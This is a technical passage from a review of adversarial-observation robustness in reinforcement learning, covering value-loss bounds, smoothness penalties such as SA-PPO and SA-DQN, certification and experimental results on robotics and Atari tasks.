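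The bounds so far grow in proportion to $d$, so for large enough $d$ they exceed the most any victim could lose. A different proof avoids this by following two runs from the same starting state, one with the attack and one without, until their actions first differ.

The two runs can share their random numbers. Suppose the victim takes $a_1$ with probability 0.9 on the true state and 0.6 on the false observation. Both runs use the same number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The victim takes $a_1$ in the unattacked run if $u < 0.9$ and in the attacked run if $u < 0.6$. Each run then has the correct action probabilities, and the actions differ only when $u$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. This happens with probability 0.3, which is the total variation distance. Such a joint draw, called a coupling, exists for any two distributions.

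As long as the actions agree, the two runs can also share the next state, so they earn the same rewards. At each step, the chance that the actions differ for the first time is at most $d$, so the two runs have agreed on every action up to and including step $t$ with probability at least $(1-d)^{t+1}$. If they have not, their rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$, the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Adding up over all steps gives

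$$V_\pi - V_{\pi'} \le (R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[1 - (1-d)^{t+1}\big] = \frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)}.$$

The proof does not assume that the adversary is memoryless. It holds for any attack that stays within the perturbation sets.

The two-state example attains this bound. Until the first wrong action, the victim earns the highest possible reward in both runs, and afterwards the attacked victim earns the lowest possible reward forever. The formula gives $2 \times 0.01/(0.5 \times 0.505) = 0.0792$, the loss calculated above. The same environment attains the bound for every $d$ and $\gamma$, so no smaller bound that depends only on $d$, $\gamma$ and the range of rewards can hold in general. At $d = 1$ the bound is $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, which is the largest loss possible in any environment.

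Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used a coupling to study how accurately a training algorithm can predict the effect of changing its policy. Their prediction accounts for the first step at which the old and new policies disagree, so only later disagreements cause an error. The error is therefore proportional to $d^2$ when $d$ is small. One line of their proof has the same denominator as the coupling bound, $(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)$, which they simplify to $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the next line. This has little effect for small policy changes, but it drops the $\gamma d$ term, which keeps the bound on attacks from exceeding the largest possible loss.

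The coupling bound also agrees with the simulation lemma, which limits the error in a policy's value when it is calculated with slightly wrong rewards and transition probabilities. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest possible version of the lemma. An attack changes the victim's expected reward in each state by at most $d$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the absolute changes in its next-state probabilities add up to at most $2d$. Substituting these values into the tightest version gives exactly the coupling bound.

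Lobel and Parr also explain why the older, linear bounds are so loose. These bounds count the same fraction of probability as diverging at every step, even if some of it has already diverged, so over a long run the total can exceed 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the two processes still share, which shrinks towards zero but never goes below it.

Near $d = 0$, the coupling bound is approximately $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,d/(1-\gamma)^2$, and no linear bound with a smaller constant can hold. This is the corrected version of Theorem 5 when rewards run from $-M$ to $M$, but if they run from 0 to $M$, the corrected constant is twice as large as necessary. Adding the same number to every reward changes $M$ but not the loss, so the range of rewards is the better measure.

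### The bounds at a realistic discount factor

The table compares the bounds for $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1. In this setting, no attack can reduce a victim's value by more than 200.

| Action shift $d$ | Theorem 5 as printed | Theorem 5 corrected | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
| 0.6 | 11,881 | 12,000 | 198.7 |
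| 1 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 200 |

Theorem 5 gives no useful bound once $d$ exceeds about 1 percent. The corrected version reaches the largest possible loss at exactly $d = 1-\gamma$. The coupling bound is about half as large at that point, but it also approaches 200 as $d$ grows. An adversary that can shift the victim's actions by 10 percent may be able to remove nearly all of the reward, at least in an environment where mistakes are as damaging as in the two-state example.

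Lobel and Parr explain the 1 percent threshold by noting that discounting by $\gamma$ has the same effect as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run lasts 100 steps on average. If the attack adds a 1 percent chance per step of falling into a trap, the agent has about an even chance of falling into it before the run ends.

Benchmarks often report the total reward over an episode without discounting, and Lobel and Parr give a version for this case too. For an episode of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

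$$H - \frac{1-d}{d}\big[1 - (1-d)^H\big].$$

With $d = 0.01$, this is 37 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step episode and 901 out of a possible 1,000 for a 1,000-step episode. A linear bound would give 50.5 and 5,005.

In the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the softened policy takes the right action with probability 0.8. It has $d = 0.6$ and loses 60 of its natural value of 80. Rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1, so the coupling bound is 99.3, while the printed bound is 11,881. Even the coupling bound is uninformative here, because a victim with a natural value of 80 and no negative rewards can lose at most 80. The coupling bound allows for a single wrong action that loses all later rewards, but in this example a wrong action loses only one reward.

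### The cost of a single mistake

To get a better estimate, one needs to know what a mistake costs. The natural action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ contains this information. Achiam and colleagues and Schulman and colleagues both build on an exact formula for the difference between two policies, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an attack, one can write it as

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\pi'}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s_t) - \pi'(a \mid s_t)\big)\, Q_\pi(s_t,a)\Big].$$

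The expectation is over the states that the attacked victim visits. In each of them, the inner sum is the expected cost of acting on the false observation once and then seeing accurately. At most a probability of $d$ moves from better actions to worse ones, so this cost is at most $d$ times the gap between the highest and lowest action values in that state. If $c$ is the largest such gap in any state, then

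$$V_\pi - V_{\pi'} \le \frac{c\,d}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the three-state example, under the softened policy, the right action has value $1 + 0.99 \times 80 = 80.2$ and the wrong action has value $0 + 0.99 \times 80 = 79.2$. The gap is 1 in every state, so the bound is $0.6/0.01 = 60$, which exactly equals the loss.

The formula also shows how the loss grows with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the victim can recover from a mistake, $c$ stays roughly constant as the horizon grows, so the loss is proportional to the horizon. If a mistake is irreversible, the victim loses reward at every later step, so $c$ is proportional to the horizon and the loss grows with the square of the horizon, at least at first.

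The next table shows the difference for $d = 0.001$. The irreversible case is the two-state example. In the recoverable case, the wrong action still gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, but the victim stays in the good state.

| Effective horizon | Loss if recoverable | Loss if irreversible | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
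| 10,000 | 20 | 18,183 | 20,000 |

When the horizon increases from 10 to 100 steps, the irreversible loss grows by a factor of 92, close to the factor of 100 expected from quadratic growth. From 1,000 to 10,000 steps, it grows by a factor of only 18. Growth stops being quadratic once the horizon is longer than about $1/d$ steps, because by then the victim has probably made its fatal mistake, and later mistakes add no further loss.

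Calculating $c$ requires knowledge of the environment, or at least good estimates of the action values. This is unavoidable because the two cases in the table have the same action shift and the same range of rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar lesson about learned simulators from Lobel and Parr's work. It suggests that better guarantees will have to come from changing what the simulator learns to do well, not from a tighter analysis of the simulation lemma.

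### Large shifts that do no harm

These results are all upper bounds on the damage, so a large action shift does not imply a large loss. Suppose that in the example with $s_0$, $g$ and $b$, the victim takes $a_1$ when it sees $s_0$ or $g$ and $a_2$ when it sees $b$. If the adversary can show $b$ in place of $g` but cannot alter what the victim sees in the other states, it can change the victim's action in $g$ with certainty, so the action shift is 1 and the coupling bound is 10. The actual loss is zero because both actions in $g$ have the same result. If the adversary could instead show $b$ only in place of $s_0$, the action shift would still be 1, but the victim would lose 89 percent of its value.

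A policy with a small action shift can still be bad. An agent that ignores its observations has $d = 0$ however badly it acts. The relevant measure for the victim is its worst-case value, and a bound guarantees only that this value is at least the natural value minus the bound. Reducing $d$ therefore helps only if it does not lower the natural value too much.

For a deterministic policy, $d$ can only be 0 or 1. It is 1 if a permitted observation changes the action in any state, however rarely the victim visits that state. When $d$ is 1, the coupling bound is trivially true because it equals the largest possible loss.

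Averaging the shift over states can tighten the bound when the adversary can cause large shifts only in rarely visited states. The proof by Achiam and colleagues requires only the average shift over the states that the victim visits *without* an attack, weighted by $\rho_\pi$, rather than the largest shift over all states. Suppose the adversary can cause a shift of 0.5 in a state that accounts for 0.1 percent of the victim's discounted time, and none elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the corrected theorem gives a useless bound of 10,000. Replacing $d$ with the average shift, 0.0005, gives a bound of 10.

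This average gives no weight to states that the victim reaches only under attack. The bound still accounts for them, because the victim can reach such a state only by first acting differently in a state that it also visits without the attack. The average includes that earlier shift, and the bound allows for the worst that can happen afterwards.

Total variation also ignores how different two actions are. If a robot with a deterministic policy turns a joint by 10.1 degrees instead of 10, the distance between the two action distributions is 1, the same as if it had turned the joint the other way. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) makes this kind of objection and prefers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

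The formula from the previous subsection gives a bound of this kind for actions. Suppose the natural action value changes by at most $K$ when an action changes by one unit, and the adversary can move a deterministic victim's action by at most $\delta$ units. Each false observation then reduces the action value by at most $K\delta$, and the total loss is at most $K\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For small changes in a motor command, this can be far below the total variation bound. The difficulty is again that $K$ depends on the environment. It may be large if the agent can come near a cliff edge, where changing an action by a tenth of a degree may greatly change its value.

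### The KL divergence and Gaussian policies

For continuous policies, Zhang and colleagues replace total variation with the KL divergence by way of Pinsker's inequality. If $D$ is the largest value of $D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}))$ over all states and permitted observations, then $d \le \sqrt{D/2}$. The corrected theorem becomes

$$V_\pi - V_{\pi'} \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{D}.$$

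The coupling bound never decreases as $d$ grows, so it also holds with $\sqrt{D/2}$ in place of $d$, provided $\sqrt{D/2} \le 1$.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) states a KL version with the constant $\sqrt{2}\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\,M$, which is missing the same factor. The two-state example does not contradict this version. The KL divergence in that example is $\ln(1/0.99) = 0.01005$, so Pinsker's inequality limits the action shift to 0.071, seven times the true shift. The resulting bound is 0.425, well above the loss of 0.0792.

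Pinsker's inequality is much closer to the truth for the policies that robots commonly use. Such a policy computes a mean action from the observation and adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. If a false observation moves the mean by a distance $\delta$, and the noise is the same in every direction, then

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad D_{TV} = 2\Phi\Big(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1,$$

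where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of $0.5\,\delta/\sigma$ on the total variation distance. For small $\delta$, the exact distance is close to $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$, so using the KL divergence overstates the shift by only 25 percent.

Theorem 6 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a different number for the same quantity, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\delta/\sigma$, or about $0.8\,\delta/\sigma$, because its proof integrates the absolute difference between the two densities without halving the result. The proof of Theorem 5 uses the usual definition, which includes the factor of one half. The table shows the effect of this difference.

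| Mean shift $\delta/\sigma$ | Exact distance | Limit from Pinsker | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 1.000 | 1.596 |

The last entry cannot be a total variation distance under the usual definition, whose maximum is 1. Combining the two theorems gives a bound about twice as large as necessary for small shifts. Unlike the missing factor in Theorem 5, this makes the guarantee weaker but not false. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which also studies SA-MDPs, uses the smaller Gaussian constant, which is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ when the noise is the same in every direction.

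The same paper uses a constant of 1/4 for softmax policies, which convert action scores into probabilities. With two actions, the probability of the first is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, whose steepest slope is 1/4. If the adversary can change the difference by up to 0.2, it can shift each action's probability by at most 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues introduce Theorem 6 for deterministic policies with continuous actions, where the total variation distance is almost always 1. Adding Gaussian noise to the action makes the distributions overlap. If a false observation moves a motor command by 0.05, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the distance from 1 to 0.197, and a standard deviation of 1 reduces it to 0.020. But the guarantee then applies to the noisy policy, so the agent has to use the noise when it acts, and enough noise to make the guarantee strong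 may make the agent bad at its task.

### Smooth policies

An adversary with a small perturbation budget cannot shift the victim's actions far if the policy changes slowly from one observation to the next. Russo and Proutiere express this with a Lipschitz condition. A policy is smooth with constant $L$ if

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid s')\big) \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

for all pairs of states. An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ then has $d \le L\varepsilon$, and their bound becomes

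$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\big(M + \gamma\|V_\pi\|\big).$$

Halving either the budget or the constant $L$ halves the bound. If a network computes the mean of a Gaussian policy, and moving the observation by one unit moves that mean by at most $k$, then $L$ is at most $k/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) similarly uses the KL divergence to apply Theorem 5 to a Gaussian policy with a Lipschitz network. It leaves the constant in Theorem 5 unspecified, so the missing factor does not affect its argument.

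A useful guarantee requires a very smooth policy. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the budget is 0.05, and the loss must not exceed 10 out of a possible 100. The coupling bound then requires $d$ to be at most 0.0011, so $L$ can be at most 0.022. Moving the observation by a whole unit, twenty times the budget, could change the action probabilities by only about 2 percent. Few useful policies respond so weakly to their observations. A policy can be much less smooth than this and still lose little under attack, but the bound cannot be used to show this without more information about the environment.

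Russo and Proutiere see some support for their result in their experiments. They trained agents with discrete actions using DQN, which learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, and agents with continuous actions using DDPG, which they describe as producing smoother policies. With a budget of 0.07, their learned attack reduced performance by 30 percent in the discrete-action version of MountainCar and by 13 percent in the continuous-action version.

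This fits the idea that smooth policies are harder to attack, but the two agents differed in their actions as well as in how they learned. The theorem also does not cover the comparison, because DDPG produces a deterministic policy, and on a continuous range of states such a policy can satisfy the Lipschitz condition in total variation only if it always takes the same action. Its motor commands may well vary smoothly, and if so, the bound based on the distance between actions, $K\delta/(1-\gamma)$, could explain its resistance.

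## Training penalties derived from the bound, and their measured effect

Ordinary training rewards an agent for acting well on accurate observations and does nothing to stop it from reacting sharply to tiny errors in them. Since the action shift limits how much value an attack can remove, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the shift to the training objective. The agent maximises its usual objective minus

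$$\kappa \sum_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Delta(s,\hat{s}),$$

where the sum runs over states the agent has visited, $\Delta$ measures how far its output moves when $\hat{s}$ replaces $s$, and the weight $\kappa$ sets how much this counts against reward. The agent still collects its experience from true observations. The false ones appear only in the calculation of the penalty.

### Three versions of the penalty

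The measure $\Delta$ depends on the learning algorithm. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, trains a policy that computes a mean action $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The penalised version, SA-PPO, uses the KL divergence between the two action distributions:

$$\Delta_{\text{PPO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)).$$

This is a squared distance in which a shift counts for less if the policy is noisier in that direction. Moving a motor command by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the distance if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.005 if the standard deviation is 1.

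DDPG trains a deterministic policy, so SA-DDPG penalises the plain distance between the two actions:

$$\Delta_{\text{DDPG}} = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat{s})\|_2.$$

The factor in front comes from Theorem 6, which assumes that noise of size $\sigma$ is added to the actions. The theorem's constant is twice what it should be, but this has no effect here because $\kappa$ multiplies the whole expression and is tuned by trial and error.

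DQN takes the action with the highest learned value $Q$, so SA-DQN penalises a loss of that action's lead. If $a^*$ is the top action on the true state,

$$\Delta_{\text{DQN}} = \max\Big\{\max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),\; -c\Big\}.$$

Suppose that under the worst permitted observation, $a^*$ has a value of 9.4 and another action has a value of 9.6. The penalty is then 0.2, and training pushes the value of $a^*$ back above the other. Once the value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by more than the small constant $c$ on every permitted observation, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training.

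### Which steps the theory supports

The theory justifies the step from lost value to total variation, once its constant is corrected, and the step from total variation to KL divergence. Several other steps are taken for convenience. For example, the bound contains the largest shift over all states, but Zhang and colleagues replace this maximum with a sum over visited states because a sum is easier to optimise.

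The version of the bound based on the average shift partly justifies this replacement, because it needs only the average over states that the victim visits without an attack. The average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\bar{D}/2}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence, so a small average penalty limits the loss. The penalty matches the bound only approximately, since training uses a finite sample of states and gives late steps the same weight as early ones.

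SA-PPO also drops the square root in Pinsker's inequality, which gives large shifts more weight. One state with a shift of 1 now adds as much to the penalty as 100 states with a shift of 0.1. SA-DQN uses a hinge in place of the total variation distance itself, which is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic choice among finitely many actions and so provides no useful gradient.

The training penalty differs from the bound most in its weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the corrected theorem guarantees a value of at least $V_\pi - 20{,}000\,Md$, where $M$ is the largest absolute reward. An agent that ignores its observations has $d = 0$ and a value of at least $-100M$. The theorem guarantees less than that for any policy with $d$ above 0.01, so maximising the guarantee would rule out almost any response to the observations. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues instead try weights between 0.003 and 1. The resulting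 agents have no guarantee of a good worst-case value, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### Finding the worst observation

To calculate the penalty, the algorithm has to find, for each state in a training batch, the observation in $B(s)$ that changes the output most. For SA-PPO, gradient ascent starting at the true state fails because the squared distance has its minimum, zero, there. The gradient is therefore also zero, and the search never moves.

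One remedy for the zero-gradient problem is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step. SA-PPO takes ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$. The search may miss the worst observation and so underestimate the true maximum. Training can then make the estimate small while a more damaging observation remains undiscovered. SA-DQN does not have the zero-gradient problem, so it can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ordinary gradient steps and moves the result back into $B(s)$ whenever it leaves.

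The alternative, convex relaxation, gives an upper bound. It replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with a looser condition that is easy to optimise over. Interval bound propagation, the form that needs the least computation, carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, one hidden unit computes $\max(x,0)$, another computes $\max(x-0.5,0)$, and the output is their difference. The hidden units lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and between 0.4 and 0.6, so the method bounds the output between 0.3 and 0.7. The true output is always 0.5 because the two units rise and fall by the same amount. The method loses this relationship because it tracks each unit's range separately.

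Such errors build up over many layers, so Zhang and colleagues used a tighter but slower relaxation to reduce them. Minimising an upper bound forces the true maximum down, whereas minimising SGLD's lower estimate may not. On one graphics card, an Atari agent took about 15 hours to train without the penalty, 40 hours with SGLD and 50 with convex relaxation.

### Certified actions

An upper bound can also prove that an attack will fail. If convex relaxation shows that no other action can overtake $a^*$ on any observation in $B(s)$, the agent's action in $s$ is certified. In test games with a budget of 1/255, 100 percent of SA-DQN's actions were certified in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. Agents trained with PGD had no certified actions in any of the four games. However, a missing certificate may only mean that the bound is too loose, and the PGD-trained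 Pong agent still won every point under attack.

If every action in an episode is certified, so is the score for that starting position. Otherwise, certifying the score requires following every action the adversary could cause. With $n$ uncertified steps and $m$ possible actions at each, there are up to $m^n$ paths, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 steps and three actions.

For continuous actions, the certificate bounds how far an action can move. On Hopper, where actions range from −1 to 1, the certified range averaged 1.45 with ordinary DDPG and 0.025 with SA-DDPG, out of a maximum of 2. How much reward the agent can lose from such a movement depends on the environment, and Zhang and colleagues considered certified rewards unattainable for most tasks.

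Policy smoothing, as *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation and uses many noisy runs to certify a lower bound on the agent's expected return under attack. The budget $\tau$ limits the total size of the adversary's perturbations over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The KL divergence between attacked and unattacked episodes is then at most $\tau^2/2\sigma^2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\tau/2\sigma$, however long the episode lasts. If $\tau$ is a fifth of $\sigma$, that is 10 percentage points. The guarantee is much weaker against an adversary with a fresh budget at each step, since 1,000 perturbations of equal length have a combined size about 32 times that of one.

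### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on simulated robots and Atari games. The SA-PPO tests used Hopper and Humanoid with a budget of 0.075 and Walker2d with a budget of 0.05. They ran each agent for 50 episodes without an attack and 50 under each of five attacks. Each entry below gives the average reward without an attack, then the average under the attack that reduced it most.

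| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168; 734 | 4,620; 914 | 5,271; 884 |
| PPO, attacked in half of training steps | 174; 42 | −11; −12 | 234; 98 |
| SA-PPO with SGLD | 3,523; 1,403 | 4,912; 2,468 | 6,624; 6,074 |
| SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 3,704; 1,224 | 4,487; 2,076 | 6,401; 4,690 |

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each task and attacked every agent. Most SA-PPO agents did better under attack than the PPO agents, and on Humanoid they also did consistently better when not attacked.

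SA-DDPG improved the results under attack on all five tasks where Zhang and colleagues tried it. For Ant, a four-legged robot, training SA-DDPG with SGLD raised the reward under the strongest attack from 142 to 2,007. In the Atari game Pong, an ordinary DQN agent under attack lost by 21 points, the worst possible score, while SA-DQN won by 21. SA-DQN also raised the score under attack in BankHeist from 56 to 1,232.

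The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, one of the five, uses the bound directly. It shows the victim the observation in $B(s)$ that maximises the KL divergence between the victim's action distributions. For a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance, this is the same search as the one inside the SA-PPO penalty. The attack requires no knowledge of rewards. It reduced PPO's reward from 5,271 to 1,140 on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it left PPO with 4,469, almost the same as under random noise (4,480).

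The Robust Sarsa attack reduced PPO's reward to 914 on Walker2d. It estimates the victim's action values from its behavior, then searches for observations that lead the victim to take low-value actions. Within the same budget, causing bad actions did far more harm than causing large changes in action, as MAD does. SA-PPO with SGLD shows the same pattern, with a reward of 4,756 under MAD and 2,606 under Robust Sarsa. An agent's resistance to MAD, the attack that resembles its training penalty, is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust.

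### Why training on attacked observations failed

The second row of the table shows the effect of attacking the agent while it learns instead of adding a penalty. This hurt performance even without an attack at test time. An Atari agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with attacks on half of its frames, following Behzadan and Munir, won Pong by only 10 points when it wasn't attacked and still lost by 21 when it was.

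These failures are partly due to the attack used in training. PPO learns the values of states but not of actions, so the attack searched for an observation that resembled a low-value state. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an observation doesn't necessarily make the agent take a bad action in the true state. The PPO results are therefore a poor test of training against a well-aimed adversary. Even a well-aimed attack can be too strong for the agent to learn anything, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adds that an attack that is too weak doesn't make the agent robust.

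A penalty avoids much of this problem because the agent still sees the true state when it acts. Zhang and colleagues also introduced the penalty gradually. For SA-PPO, they raised the budget from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training so the agent could learn the task first.

### Why the penalty works although the bound is nearly empty

Even with the penalty, the certified limits on KL divergence that Zhang and colleagues report are too high for the bound to guarantee much. The penalty reduced the limit on Walker2d from 31.6 to 0.098. Even if 0.098 held in every state, Pinsker's inequality would allow an action shift of 0.22, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the coupling bound would then permit 97 percent of the largest possible loss. On Humanoid the limit fell from 925,140 to 3.5, which is still too high for Pinsker's inequality to constrain the shift. Under the strongest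 attack tested, the penalized agents lost 54 percent of their reward on Walker2d and 27 percent on Humanoid.

The bound's constant is a worst case because the bound has to cover environments where a single wrong action is fatal. If most mistakes are easy to correct, halving the shift in the policy's action distribution roughly halves the loss, whatever the constant is. The penalty only needs to reduce that shift, and its weight $\kappa$ can be tuned to the task.

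Much of the sensitivity that the smoothness penalty removes was probably useless. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, distinguish between two sources of vulnerability. One is a neural network's tendency to respond erratically to small changes in its input, which the penalty addresses directly. The improvement on Humanoid without an attack fits this explanation, since removing erratic responses should also help when observations are accurate.

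The other source is the task itself. Nakanishi and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. With clear vision the narrow bridge is better, but in fog the agent should take the wide one. A penalty on changes in action can steady the agent's steps on the narrow bridge, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the other route, because the penalty does not depend on how bad a mistake would be.

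### When the agent needs to be sensitive

The penalty can also suppress responses that the agent needs, because it counts all changes in action alike, including correct responses to a difference in the true state. In Freeway, SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored 30 both with and without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 34 without an attack. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger $\kappa$ gives tighter certificates but lowers performance.

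*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) studied this trade-off by building the limit into the network. However the network is trained, its output cannot change by more than $L$ times the change in its input. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Without disturbances, the best policy has sharp boundaries where a tiny change in angle switches the motor from full force one way to full force the other.

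A limit of $L = 4$ smoothed these boundaries and reduced the test reward only slightly, to −157 from −153 for an unrestricted network. Under a small attack, or when observations were delayed by a tenth of a second, the smooth policy but not the unrestricted one kept the pendulum upright. With $L = 3$, performance fell even without a disturbance. The useful range of $L$ was therefore narrow, and its lower end depended on how sharply the agent had to react in the task.

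Spectral normalisation, the usual way to enforce the limit, also leaves the network much less freedom than the stated limit allows. It restricts the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then multiplies these factors to get a limit for the whole network. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer's largest factor is 1, so the calculated limit is 1, but together the layers shrink both coordinates to a tenth of their size.

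In Pong, agents with spectral normalisation never learned to win when $L$ was 20 or less. Barbara and colleagues got better results from "Sandwich" layers, which account for the nonlinear units and allow individual layers to stretch their inputs more as long as the whole network stays within its limit. With $L = 10$, random noise made such an agent lose only when it was strong enough to make the game difficult even for a human.

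*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) warns that a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that an existing agent is fragile. Calculated upper bounds on the constant can also be loose. For example, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that removing weights from a network never worsens one such bound, but the bound may be far above the network's true sensitivity.

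### The claim that optimal policies are already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that robustness and performance need not conflict at all. They observe that a small perturbation usually leaves the best action unchanged, and build this into a modified model, the intrinsic SA-MDP. Its adversary may show only observations from

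$$B^*(s) = \{\hat{s} \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\},$$

where $Q^*$ gives the optimal action values without an attack. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), made the same restriction as an assumption about all states.

In this model, the policy that is optimal without an attack is also optimal under the worst attack, from every starting state. On any permitted observation, the policy takes an action that is also optimal in the true state, so it keeps its unattacked value, and no policy under attack can earn more than that. In the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, $S_1$ requires a different action from $S_2$ and $S_3$, so the adversary in the intrinsic model cannot disguise $S_1$. The policy that always takes the right action therefore keeps its value of 100, whereas its worst-case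 value in the original model is 0.

The argument then depends on how often the restriction matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that $B^*(s)$ and $B(s)$ differ only within $\varepsilon$ of states where the best action is tied or where $Q^*$ jumps. They conclude that in complex tasks these exceptions occupy a negligible share, roughly $\varepsilon^k$, of a $k$-dimensional state space. But that estimate holds only if the ties occur at isolated points. When $Q^*$ is continuous, ties form the boundaries between regions with different best actions. Such a boundary is normally a surface, so the strip within $\varepsilon$ of it has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon$. In a unit square divided down the middle, a budget of 0.05 affects 10 percent of the states, whereas $\varepsilon^k$ would give 0.25 percent. An agent may also spend most of its time near a boundary, as a balanced pendulum does.

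A better argument for their position is that mistakes near a boundary often lose little value. Suppose $Q^*$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states. If a false observation within $\varepsilon$ of the true state makes the optimal policy choose the wrong action, that action is worse by at most $2K\varepsilon$, since it is the best one at the false observation. The formula for the loss from single mistakes then limits the total loss to $2K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 10. The bound fails where $Q^*$ is steep or jumps, as at the edge of a cliff.

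### Why trained agents are fragile anyway

If optimal policies are often robust, ordinary agents must collapse under attack for another reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. Standard algorithms reduce the average error over visited states, but a network with a tiny average error can still be vulnerable almost everywhere. Suppose the states lie on a line and the agent errs only in intervals 0.0001 wide, one in every 0.1. The agent is wrong in only 0.1 percent of states, but an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can reach one of these intervals from any state. Training that limits the largest error, rather than the average, rules this out.

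The CAR method therefore trains on the worst observation in each $B(s)$ and gives the most weight to the states with the largest errors. In Atari tests with an attack budget of 1/255, agents trained on average error scored 43,795 in RoadRunner without an attack and 0 under one. Agents trained with CAR scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 under one. These results support the explanation for Atari, where noise of this size rarely changes which action is best.

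The evidence is less direct for robots. The theorems assume finitely many actions, but a robot's best motor command usually changes slightly with every change in its state. When it does, $B^*(s)$ contains little besides $s$ itself, and the intrinsic model allows almost no attacks. Good results on robot tasks therefore show that the training method works, but they do not test the theorems.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

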